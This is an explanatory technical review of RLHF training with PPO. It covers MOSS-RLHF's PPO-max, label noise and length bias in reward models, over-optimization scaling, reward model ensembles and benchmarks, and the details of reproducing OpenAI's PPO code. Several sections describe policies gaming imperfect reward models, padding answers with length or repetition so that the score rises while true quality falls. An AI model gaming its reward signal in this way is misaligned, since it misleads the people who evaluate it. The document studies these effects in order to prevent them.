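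It's less clear that the penalty produces a better model than stopping early. Gao and colleagues had found that the two gave similar results, and they turned the penalty off for the rest of their experiments. Zheng and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because a penalty strong enough to keep the policy close to its starting point will keep the graphs steady for thousands of steps, but plain PPO might pass through an equally good model before collapsing. They did not compare the penalty with early stopping. The penalty still has a practical advantage for a group that can't afford human judgements to decide when to stop.

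PPO's clipping was no substitute for the KL penalty. Zheng and colleagues tried different limits on the ratio between new and old token probabilities and found little effect on the results, although clipping had helped Schulman and colleagues a lot with simulated robots. The ratio compares the policy only with the version that generated the current batch. If each batch makes a token 1.2 times as probable, ten batches can make it more than six times as probable, and clipping does little to prevent this. The KL penalty always compares the policy with the original model, so it grows as the policy drifts further away.

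The team also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over many tokens. The entropy at one position is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69. The bonus should discourage the near-certainty of a collapsed policy, but nothing in it distinguishes sensible alternatives from nonsense. With LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the entropy is highest, at 10.4, when the policy picks every word at random.

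The program therefore needs a cap on the bonus, and training was extremely sensitive to its value. In one comparison, changing the cap by 10% made training fail. Even when the bonus worked, it had no clear advantage over the KL penalty, which, unlike the bonus, favours sensible alternatives because it compares the policy with a competent language model.

PPO normally discards sampled answers after a few updates because they no longer reflect what the policy would write. Zheng and colleagues also simulated the opposite extreme, never discarding any, by treating the reference model as the source of all the answers. Training fluctuated less than they had expected, and only in its later stages. Combining this setup with the KL penalty made training steadier still, but the final model was worse.

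### Starting the value model and the policy

The λ parameter in generalized advantage estimation partly determines how much the advantages depend on the value model. Zheng and colleagues set it to 0.9, where AlpacaFarm had used 1. With λ at 0.9 and no discounting, the error at the final token, where the reward model's score arrives, gets 35% of its full weight in the advantage of a token ten places earlier, and only 0.5% at fifty places. The advantages early in a long answer therefore come almost entirely from changes in the value model's own predictions, so a poor value model does a lot of damage.

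OpenAI had initialized its value model from the reward model. Zheng and colleagues saw a mismatch, since a reward model scores finished answers and a value model has to judge unfinished ones. They tried initializing it from the SFT model instead, with a new random output layer. Early training differed, but both versions converged to similar results.

AlpacaFarm had found that starting the value model from the reward model worked much better. MOSS-RLHF ran its test on top of PPO-max, which normally trains the value model before PPO begins. This difference may matter, because that step could make up for a poor starting point.

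This advance training was the more useful change. The team trained only the value model until its prediction error was close to zero, then began training the policy. Without this step, early updates push the policy in no consistent direction because the value model's predictions are still inaccurate. Zheng and colleagues recommend it as a replacement for learning-rate warm-up, and later work on reasoning models used the idea again.

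Although the report is devoted to implementation details, it describes the procedure only briefly and leaves readers to guess some of the details. At one point it has "reward model" where the team must have meant the value model. In March 2024, a reader asked on OpenLMLab's Issues page for the project how the team had carried out the procedure.

Zheng and colleagues also tried PPO on the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. The policy's language ability deteriorated badly, and its rewards stayed below those of the fine-tuned version. They concluded that supervised fine-tuning is indispensable. Their result does show that skipping it is risky, but the conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because the trlX team later ran PPO successfully on a base model of almost the same size, and Anthropic had also skipped training on example answers.

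### What PPO-max combines

PPO-max puts the team's preferred choices together:

- It normalizes rewards with a running mean and standard deviation, then clips them.
- It subtracts a KL penalty at every token.
- It starts the value model from the reward model and trains it before PPO begins.
- It clips the value model's loss, so that one batch can't change the predictions too much.
- It limits the overall size of each gradient.
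- It keeps only a small store of past answers.
- It mixes in updates on ordinary pretraining text, as OpenAI had done.

The order of the first two steps matters because clipping limits the reward model's score but not the penalty. This caps what the policy can gain by using a phrase the reward model overrates, however large the error. For example, if the limit is 1 and the KL coefficient is 0.05, the highest score an answer can get is 1, and the penalty cancels it once the answer's total log-ratio reaches 20.

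The evidence for the other parts is uneven. Gradient clipping made no visible difference in the team's tests, and they kept it because PPO implementations usually include it. Clipping both the rewards and the value loss was not one of the two combinations that converged in the earlier experiments, although the KL penalty may make that less important.

PPO-max ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. That is about 46 passes over the 28,000 prompts if a step means one batch of 128 answers, or about 11 if it means an update on 32 answers. AlpacaFarm's best models appeared within two passes.

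Some of these choices are still common. Swift, an open training library, uses a default KL coefficient of 0.05 for PPO, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL term as preventing RLHF from exploiting its reward model.

### Results against the supervised models

Zheng and colleagues used PPO-max to train an English and a Chinese model, and had people compare each with its SFT version on prompts that neither had seen in training. These are the English results:

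| Prompts | RLHF model preferred | SFT model preferred | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 62% | 5% | 33% |
| Helpful | 44% | 30% | 26% |

Excluding ties, the RLHF model won about 93% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 59% on helpfulness. The helpfulness figure is close to trlX's result on questions from the same Anthropic data. The Chinese model also improved on both kinds of prompt. GPT-4's ratings broadly matched those of the human judges, but included more ties on the harmlessness prompts and showed a larger gain in helpfulness.

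The harmlessness result is impressive, but the SFT model was easy to beat. When asked for a scam aimed at old people, it described one step by step, while the RLHF model refused. A refusal could win a comparison without being a good answer. Jiqizhixin's *FudanNLP团队最新成果,借助RLHF实现人类对齐的MOSS-RLHF来了* (2023), a Chinese news report on the release, reproduces an exchange about stealing a wallet. The RLHF model falsely claimed that nobody can take a wallet from a back pocket without the owner noticing, then gave advice on preventing theft.

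Some of the gain in helpfulness may have come from longer answers, as in AlpacaFarm, and the team did not adjust the results for length. The team also generated both models' test answers with a penalty on repeated words. This would have helped more with a policy that tended to repeat itself, so the test may hide some of the behavior the team was trying to prevent.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of PPO-max. The judges compared its models with SFT models, but ordinary PPO had already beaten SFT in AlpacaFarm and would do so again in trlX. To show that PPO-max produces better models as well as steadier training, the team would have had to compare it with plain PPO stopped before the collapse.

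### The comparison with ChatGPT

The report's introduction describes the models' alignment performance as comparable to ChatGPT's. The evidence comes only from comparisons on harmless prompts, judged by GPT-4. With PPO-max, the English model's losses to ChatGPT fell from 45% to 24% of comparisons, and the Chinese model's fell from 37% to 29%.

These are real improvements, especially in English. But fewer losses can mean more ties as well as more wins, and Zheng and colleagues write in the results section that their models still lag behind ChatGPT. They did not compare helpfulness, which is what most users would notice. At most, the claim holds for how the models handle harmful requests.

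The Chinese model also lost some knowledge during PPO, and its score fell on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. Mixing pretraining text into the updates recovered part of the loss, as it had for OpenAI. The report treats this mixing as an addition to PPO-max in the C-Eval comparison but lists it elsewhere as part of the method, so it is unclear whether the models in the other tests were trained with it.

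Zheng and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. The introduction mentions 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, but the study mainly covers the smaller size, and they did not investigate how the results change with scale. They prioritized stability over final quality and acknowledge that stable training does not guarantee a good model. They also had no measurement that could predict, during training, how good the finished model would be.

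A version of the paper with a shorter title, *Delve into PPO* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), won the best paper award at a workshop on instruction tuning at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Rui Zheng, the first author, told Jiqizhixin that PPO was the key to stable training but that the quality of the reward model set the upper limit on performance. The group's second report, in January 2024, was about reward models.

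## Noise and length bias in open reward models

Open projects usually judged a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scored the preferred answer higher. MOSS-RLHF had already shown that accuracy was not enough, because its 200-step reward model was accurate but gave poor PPO results.

Zheng and colleagues did not explain why, but accuracy ignores the size of the gap between scores, which matters in PPO. A reward model gets the same credit for scoring the better answer 0.1 points higher as for scoring it 3 points higher. In PPO, a modest KL penalty could cancel the 0.1-point lead but not the 3-point one. The value model also starts as a copy of the reward model, so poorly developed scores harm both the rewards and the initial value estimates.

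The team read the test pairs on which the reward models' scores conflicted most strongly with human preferences. In Chinese, the overrated answers were much longer and often contained invented facts. For example, one question asked who the gymnast Zou Kai was. People preferred an answer that correctly said he was born in Sichuan in 1988. The reward model gave a far higher score to a longer answer, which said he was born in Hunan in 1981 and competed at the 2000 Olympics, when he was actually 12.

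The English example was a request for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry. One answer confidently but wrongly called kleicha a porridge and offered a link, while a longer answer only asked for more details. The reward model preferred the shorter, incorrect answer, so length bias does not explain its choice.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels in HH-RLHF

The English reward model was less accurate than the Chinese one. Zheng and colleagues blamed the data, because many HH-RLHF pairs contain two answers of similar quality. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, measured the problem. They trained ten reward models, all based on Llama 2 7B, on the same pairs in different orders. The strength of a preference is the average lead that the ten models give the preferred answer:

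strength = (1/10) Σ ( r_m(x, y_w) − r_m(x, y_l) )

where r_m is the score from the m-th model. For about a quarter of the training pairs the strength was negative, so the models on average favoured the rejected answer even though they had trained on the opposite label. A refusal to give out a singer's home address beat an answer that offered it by 9.16 points. Two near-identical replies to a request for a running routine, each asking what kind the user wanted, were 0.0027 points apart.

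As a check, the team sorted the validation pairs by strength and had GPT-4 label them again:

| Group of 500 pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the original label |
|---|---|
| Lowest strength | 16.4% |
| Strength near zero | 54.4% |
| Highest strength | 95.6% |

They also divided the training data into tenths by strength and trained a separate reward model on each. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were close to chance. By this measure, about a fifth of the labels look wrong and another fifth ambiguous.

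This second test is weaker than it looks because the lowest groups consist of labels that contradict what the models learned from the whole dataset. A model trained only on those labels was almost bound to learn the reverse. The GPT-4 check is more independent, though some of the labels GPT-4 rejected may reflect real minority preferences.

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to flip the labels of the pairs with the lowest strength. Another was label smoothing, which treats a label as probably right instead of certainly right:

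loss = −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability that the labelled answer is better. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the score gap grows. With α at 0.1, the smoothed loss is lowest when p is 0.9, which is a gap of 2.2 points, and it rises if the gap grows further.

The third remedy, an adaptive margin, demands a larger gap for stronger preferences:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m )

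where m is the pair's strength. If m is 2, a lead of 2 points gives the same loss as a tie would without the margin. (The paper prints m outside the sigmoid, where it would be a constant and have no effect on training.)

To see how the reward models affected PPO, the team turned off the KL penalty, which their first report had found critical for stability. With the ordinary reward model, and with the one trained with only a margin, KL divergence rose sharply late in training and fluctuated widely. With the reward models trained with flipped labels, or with both smoothing and a margin, it rose at a steady rate and perplexity stayed fairly stable. Some of the instability that the KL penalty had controlled therefore came from bad labels.

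With steadier training, the new policies showed a clear improvement over the ordinary reward model on 100 harmful prompts and a smaller one on 100 helpful prompts, as judged by GPT-4.

The ordinary and margin-only reward models scored highest on the original validation labels, because a model can score well there by learning the labels' mistakes. A group that chose by held-out accuracy would have picked the two models that made PPO unstable.

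Clean labels still describe old answers, while PPO keeps producing new ones. Wang and colleagues found that the reward model became worse at telling the policy's newer answers apart. Their method for this, MetaRM, has three steps:

1. It temporarily adjusts the reward model so that its scores for the policy's current answers spread out.
2. It computes the usual loss on the old preference pairs with the adjusted weights.
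3. It applies the resulting gradient to the original weights.

The team alternated this with PPO. On helpfulness prompts, people preferred the policy to the SFT model in 44% of comparisons after one round and 69% after three, but 65% after four. The method is cheap because it needs no new labels, but it has no information about which of the new answers are better.

### How much of the gain was length

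Flipping suspicious labels can't remove a bias that most labels share, such as the preference for long answers in AlpacaFarm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of PPO's gain in reward came from length alone.

"A Long Way to Go" trained LLaMA 7B with LoRA on three datasets: human comparisons of WebGPT's answers, Stack Exchange votes, and RLCD, which contains pairs of replies that a language model wrote when prompted for better and worse ones. It grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the rewards of the SFT and PPO models within each band, so any remaining gain could not come from longer answers.

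| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, PPO model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward gain from PPO | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because few SFT and PPO answers there had similar lengths. Tripling the KL penalty kept the lengths closer, and the share was then 15%. On Stack Exchange, the SFT answers were already near the length limit, so PPO could gain less by adding words.

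Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

L is a target length. For WebGPT it was 156 tokens, so an answer of 156 tokens earned 1 point and an answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5, whatever they contained. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators compared each method with the SFT model:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
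|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| The same, without a KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons did no better than counting tokens. The simulated annotators' preference for long answers does not seem to fully explain this, because choosing the longest of eight SFT answers barely helped on WebGPT and RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the ones from PPO with the length formula. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with description. The drop in the third row on those two datasets fits this explanation. The study used no human judges, so the result casts as much doubt on simulated win rates as on PPO.

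The preference data only mildly favoured longer answers, which won 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack Exchange pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. The reward models amplified this bias. Across eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD.

Singhal and colleagues traced the exaggeration to how the reward models learned. On most pairs, the gap between the two answers' scores stayed near zero throughout training. A small number of easy pairs, in which the preferred answer was usually the longer one, had a disproportionate effect. When the models made a confident mistake, they had usually picked the longer answer.

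The team tried to fix this at several points. Dropping long answers from PPO or deducting points for length often stopped the reward from rising at all. The team also balanced the preference data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack Exchange, this reduced the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 62%, but the resulting policy won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. On RLCD, the policy from the balanced data lost to ordinary PPO.

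They also added off-topic answers as extra rejected examples, which had helped Rosset's team rank Stack Exchange answers. The reward model's accuracy stayed about the same or improved on all three datasets, but the policy improved only on Stack Exchange. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than one with 7 billion.

Length isn't the only shortcut, as StackLLaMA's repeated code marks showed, and the bias toward long answers doesn't appear in every kind of preference data. A reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data slightly favoured short answers, probably because refusals are short.

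### When a higher score makes answers worse

A feature such as length can predict quality fairly well among ordinary answers but very poorly among extreme ones. Gao and colleagues think this kind of failure is the main cause of the fall in true quality during over-optimization. Random error in the scores is a milder problem. In their simplest model, if the errors vary as much as true quality does, half of any apparent gain is real, so quality still rises, but more slowly than the score.

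Their formula for PPO has a counterpart for best-of-n sampling:

gold score = d (α − β d)

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants α and β differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / (2β). Its KL divergence follows directly from the number of answers, as log n − (n − 1)/n, so best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.8 and best-of-1024 only 5.9. PPO moves much further from the starting policy for a similar improvement.

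This example PPO curve uses the earlier formula, d (α − β log d), with illustrative values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 rather than Gao and colleagues' measurements.

| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 225 | 15 | 0.44 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.01 |

The top of the curve is fairly flat, so stopping anywhere between a divergence of 25 and 100 loses little quality. At a divergence of 400, the policy is no better than the SFT model, even though the reward model's score has kept rising roughly in proportion to d.

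In the PPO experiments, a larger reward model lowered β and left α almost unchanged. In this example, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.08 raises the peak gold score from 0.74 to 1.25 and moves the peak to a divergence of about 245. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more useful training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 win rates replace the gold score.

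Collecting new preference data improves a reward model more than repeating old data. Gao and colleagues trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons for four passes and reached a loss of 0.684, barely better than the 0.693 expected from chance. One pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons gave a loss of 0.655.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

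gain in quality ∝ √( min(K, log M) )

Once the allowed KL divergence exceeds roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons, moving further from the starting policy brings no more benefit. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the maximum benefit by only about 12%. The rule closely fitted the experiments, including those with noisy labels, but they tested best-of-n and a way of reweighting the policy's answers, not PPO. Because PPO produces much larger divergences, an open project couldn't simply use log M as its limit.

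### Using several reward models at once

If a policy is exploiting one reward model's mistake, a second reward model may not share it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this on open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and most of their reward models only 44 million. AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. They trained five reward models on the same data, with different random starting values and data orders, and combined the scores in three ways. Here are two invented answers:

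| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.4, 1.5, 1.3, 1.5, 1.3 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| Answer B | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 4.0 | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

One reward model badly overrates answer B. B still ranks first by mean score, but A ranks first by lowest score or when a variance penalty is applied.

With best-of-n and clean labels, all three methods beat a single reward model by up to about 30% in final gold score. When Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, the advantage grew to about 75%, but the mean, unlike the two cautious methods, now over-optimized. The larger benefit under noise fits AlpacaFarm's finding that noisy simulated labels led to over-optimization.

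PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the cautious methods reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimization, which restricted the policy so much that its final score fell. The ensemble runs stayed stable even when the team extended them from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

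PPO with a single reward model produced long, repetitive answers. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one policy named it and then repeated several times that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines.

An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. These five models were trained on the same labels and differed only in their random seeds, so if they all favoured longer answers, even the most cautious rule for combining their scores would too. The gold model might not reveal this bias either, because it was trained on AlpacaFarm's human labels, which favoured longer answers.

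Memory was another obstacle for open projects. Five frozen reward models with 7 billion parameters each would take 70 GB. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that uses less memory, a single network with three separate scoring layers. In PPO runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, it did about as well as three full reward models.

### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

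Open reward models had no common test until 2024. A team could report accuracy on its own held-out pairs, but accuracy on Anthropic's data is not comparable to accuracy on Stack Exchange votes. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a shared set of 2,985 prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. Some pairs consist of working code and code with a bug. The benchmark's public leaderboard ranked ordinary reward models alongside models trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as scores.

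*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after RLHF. Other benchmarks were designed to cover what RewardBench missed. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects small changes in content and is unaffected by differences in style. It therefore targets a weakness similar to the one Singhal and colleagues had found.

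*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built from new human prompts. Models score about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 cases in six categories, including factuality, mathematics and following precise instructions. Most cases offer one good answer and three bad ones. Part of the drop must come from this format, because a reward model that picks the better answer in 90% of separate pairs would rank the good answer first among four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

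The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* tested language models as judges on it. Reward models had also become much larger by then. Aouad and colleagues took their gold scores from one with 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as MOSS-RLHF's.

Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with performance in actual use. The benchmark is therefore useful for ruling out weak reward models, but a correlation across many models is little help in predicting which of two good ones will work better with a particular policy in PPO. Small differences in test results can mislead even when the reward models are nearly identical. Among Coste and colleagues' five such models, the one with the worst validation loss did not over-optimize in best-of-n sampling, while some with lower losses did.

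In the experiments on both noise and length, some reward models lost accuracy on ordinary test labels but still led to better PPO training or better answers. Later PPO tests used larger reward models, but in 2023 a group choosing between two similar reward models would have had to run PPO with each and compare the answers.

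## Reproducing OpenAI's PPO code detail by detail

Groups that compared reward models by running PPO with each one had to trust their PPO code, which was hard in 2023. One way to find hidden bugs is to run new code with the same data and settings as code that is known to work, then compare the numbers at each step. Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra did this with OpenAI's 2019 code and reported the result in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* in October 2023.

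OpenAI's code trains GPT-2 to continue passages from books. Labelers picked the most positive and happy of four continuations for the sentiment task and the most vivid one for the descriptiveness task. About 5,000 choices per task were enough. In the main 2019 experiments, which used a larger model than the public code supports, Ziegler and colleagues found that people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

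Running OpenAI's old code took some effort. It splits one large batch across eight GPUs, and it runs out of memory on a single GPU or on eight Nvidia V100s with 16 GB each. Its version of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, doesn't work on the newer A100s. The team therefore needed eight 32 GB V100s, which only Amazon rented out. Part of OpenAI's text data had also been lost or corrupted, so the team substituted similar datasets.

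The new PyTorch program produced learning curves nearly identical to OpenAI's on both tasks. This is good evidence that the two programs do the same thing, but not that everything they do is correct. For example, the team suspected a bug in OpenAI's code because every GPU shuffles its data with the same random seed.

### Padding and the end of the text

When a program pads short prompts to fill a batch, the model has to ignore the padding tokens. It also has to number the real tokens as if the padding were absent, because a token's position is one of the model's inputs. In this example from Hugging Face, the prompt "usually" has two padding tokens after it, and the answer is ", he would":

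| Token | usually | padding | padding | , | he | would |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Corrected position | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Without the correction, the comma counts as the fourth token instead of the second. The program still runs, because 3 is a valid position, but the probabilities of an answer depend on how much padding its prompt needed. With the correction, the new program's outputs agreed with OpenAI's to about three decimal places.

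Hugging Face's software made this easy to get wrong. Users have to supply the corrected positions when they compute probabilities, but not when they generate text, because the generation routine computes the positions itself. According to a comment in the team's code, generation collapsed when they supplied the positions for that step too.

Reproducing how OpenAI's code ends an answer caused similar trouble. The code always samples 24 tokens, even after the model produces the end-of-text token. It then cuts the answer at the first full stop from the 16th token onward and gives the shortened text to the reward model. An answer with no full stop in that range gets a fixed score of −1. Hugging Face's library stops at the end-of-text token by default. If a user turns this off in the settings for a single call, the model's stored settings turn it back on without an error message, and the policy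 trains on different text from OpenAI's.

### Probabilities that should match

Both probabilities in PPO's ratio must describe the distribution the policy sampled from, and sampling temperature can cause a mismatch. A language model outputs logits, one number for each possible token, which the program converts to probabilities. OpenAI's code first divides the logits by a temperature of 0.7, which favours the likelier tokens. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% without the division and 81% and 19% with it.

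The program must repeat the division when it computes probabilities for the clipped objective and the KL penalty. Otherwise, it records 73% for a token that the policy picks 81% of the time. When Hugging Face informally tested training without the division, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse. The TRL users whose KL penalty turned into a bonus had a similar mismatch.

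Another cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Two passes over the same answer then give different probabilities even if the weights haven't changed. Hugging Face explained in its 2024 follow-up that PPO's ratio should be exactly 1 before the first update on a batch, but with dropout it isn't. Clipping then responds to random noise, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. OpenAI had turned dropout off when training the policy.

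Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) later reported a third mismatch. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, generation and training gave slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In one example, the ratios between these probabilities ranged from 0.89 to 1.09 before any update. This difference alone pushed some ratios past PPO's clipping limits, so training lost the gradient for about 3% of the data.

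Checking that the ratio starts at 1 would reveal both dropout and the rounding problem, but not a forgotten temperature, because that mistake affects both probabilities equally and leaves their ratio at 1.

### The scale of the rewards

Several settings in OpenAI's code assume a particular scale for the reward model's scores. Both before and after training the reward model, the code therefore normalizes the scores so that answers from the original language model have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The fixed score of −1 for an answer without a full stop then lies one standard deviation below a typical answer. If a program skips the normalization and typical answers score −5, an answer without a full stop scores 4 points more than a typical one, and PPO will teach the policy to leave out full stops. The strength of the KL penalty also depends on the scale of the scores.

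OpenAI's code also normalizes advantages and rewards within each minibatch, which it calls whitening. For rewards, it then adds the mean back, so the average reward doesn't change. TensorFlow and PyTorch define variance differently by default. For nine rewards evenly spaced from 1.2 to 2.0, TensorFlow gives a variance of 0.067 and whitens the lowest reward to 0.05, while PyTorch gives 0.075 and 0.14. The difference nearly disappears with the thousands of tokens in a real batch.

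The whitening code multiplies by a function that returns one over the square root of the variance. A reader commented under the post that it should divide by that function instead. Dividing would multiply the values by the standard deviation, so widely spread advantages would end up even further apart.

Newcomers also couldn't rely on the published papers for such details. Hugging Face found that OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper omits a square root from its description of the reward model's starting weights. For the smallest GPT-2, whose layers are 768 numbers wide, the misprint would make these weights about 28 times too small.

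### The adaptive KL controller

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same KL coefficient but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they adjusted the coefficient after every batch to keep the KL divergence near a target:

e = clip( KL / target − 1, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 e)

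The clipping limits each change in β to 2%, so β takes about 35 batches to double even if the KL divergence is ten times the target. In the runs that Hugging Face reproduced, β started at 0.15 and the target was 6.

OpenAI's code replaces the 0.1 with the number of answers in the batch divided by 10,000. If a programmer counts batches instead, and passes 1 where the code expects 1,024, β changes by at most 0.002% per batch, so it is effectively fixed even though the run looks normal.

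A fixed coefficient is not necessarily worse. *VinePPO* (2024) notes that most recent implementations no longer use the controller, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* also keeps the coefficient constant.

### The same epsilon in two versions of Adam

The most surprising difference was in the Adam optimizer. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square. It divides m by the square root of v so that weights with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. A small constant, epsilon (ε), keeps it from dividing by almost zero.

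Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects them. The original paper on Adam gives two ways to write the correction. PyTorch follows one and TensorFlow the other:

PyTorch: change = α_t m / ( √v + ε √(1 − β₂^t) )

TensorFlow: change = α_t m / ( √v + ε )

Here t is the number of the update, α_t is the corrected learning rate and β₂, usually 0.999, controls how slowly v changes. (It has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) In PyTorch, the factor √(1 − β₂^t) shrinks epsilon early in training. With ε set to 10⁻⁵ in both libraries, the values that take effect are:

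| Update | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 5,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |

The effect depends on the size of the gradient. If a weight's first gradient is 10⁻³, PyTorch changes the weight by 99% of the learning rate and TensorFlow by 76%. If the gradient is 10⁻⁵, PyTorch changes it by 50% of the learning rate and TensorFlow by only 3%. For weights with small gradients, TensorFlow acts like an automatic learning-rate warm-up. Someone who copied OpenAI's settings into PyTorch would lose this warm-up.

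To measure the effect, Hugging Face saved the prompts, answers and rewards from a run of OpenAI's code and trained on them with PyTorch's Adam and with a TensorFlow-style Adam written in PyTorch. All three runs thus learned from the same data. These are the results from the start of training:

| Measurement | OpenAI's code | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL between old and new policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
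| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Highest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Lowest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the policy moved about six times as far in KL terms, and PPO clipped ratios 4.4 times as often. Changing only the optimizer brought the numbers back to nearly their original values (last column), so the optimizer was responsible for the difference.

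For the smallest GPT-2, the difference hardly affected final performance. For GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion parameters), the larger early updates caused spikes in both the reward and the KL divergence. On the sentiment task, the KL divergence reached 17.5 with one random seed, almost three times the target. Open projects in 2023 mostly trained models several times larger than GPT-2 XL. The team compared only these two sizes, but if the trend continued in larger models, many of those projects had this problem without knowing it.

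Hugging Face also suggested that PyTorch's Adam might contribute to the negative KL values that TRL users saw. The average change in log-probability was 1.7 times as large with PyTorch's Adam, which would also make the KL penalty larger in the next batch. Training might then reduce the penalty instead of raising the reward model's score, and push the KL below zero. The team did not test this. It can't be the whole explanation, because the average KL can't be negative when sampling is correct, but aggressive updates could make a policy exploit a sampling mistake sooner.

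A larger epsilon isn't better for every kind of training. In pretraining, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) found that lowering epsilon from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ made early training more stable and sped up learning. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) found little difference between values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁵. Reinforcement learning has tended to use larger values than supervised learning, according to *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023). One plausible reason is that the value model is still inaccurate during PPO's first updates, which makes large steps riskier.

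### The summarization run that didn't work

OpenAI's 2019 code also covers summarization, but Hugging Face stopped its reproduction there after finding the training slow and brittle. One run used only about 30% of the GPUs' capacity and took almost four days on a machine that cost $31.212 an hour, or about $3,000 in total. DeepSpeed-Chat had listed a price of $290 for PPO on a 13-billion-parameter model, which is more than 100 times the size of the 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI's public code trains.

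Hugging Face's run also did not reproduce the behavior of OpenAI's 2019 summarization models, which OpenAI called "smart copiers" because they copied whole sentences from the source but skipped irrelevant openings such as greetings. The reward went up, but the policy overfitted to the reward model.

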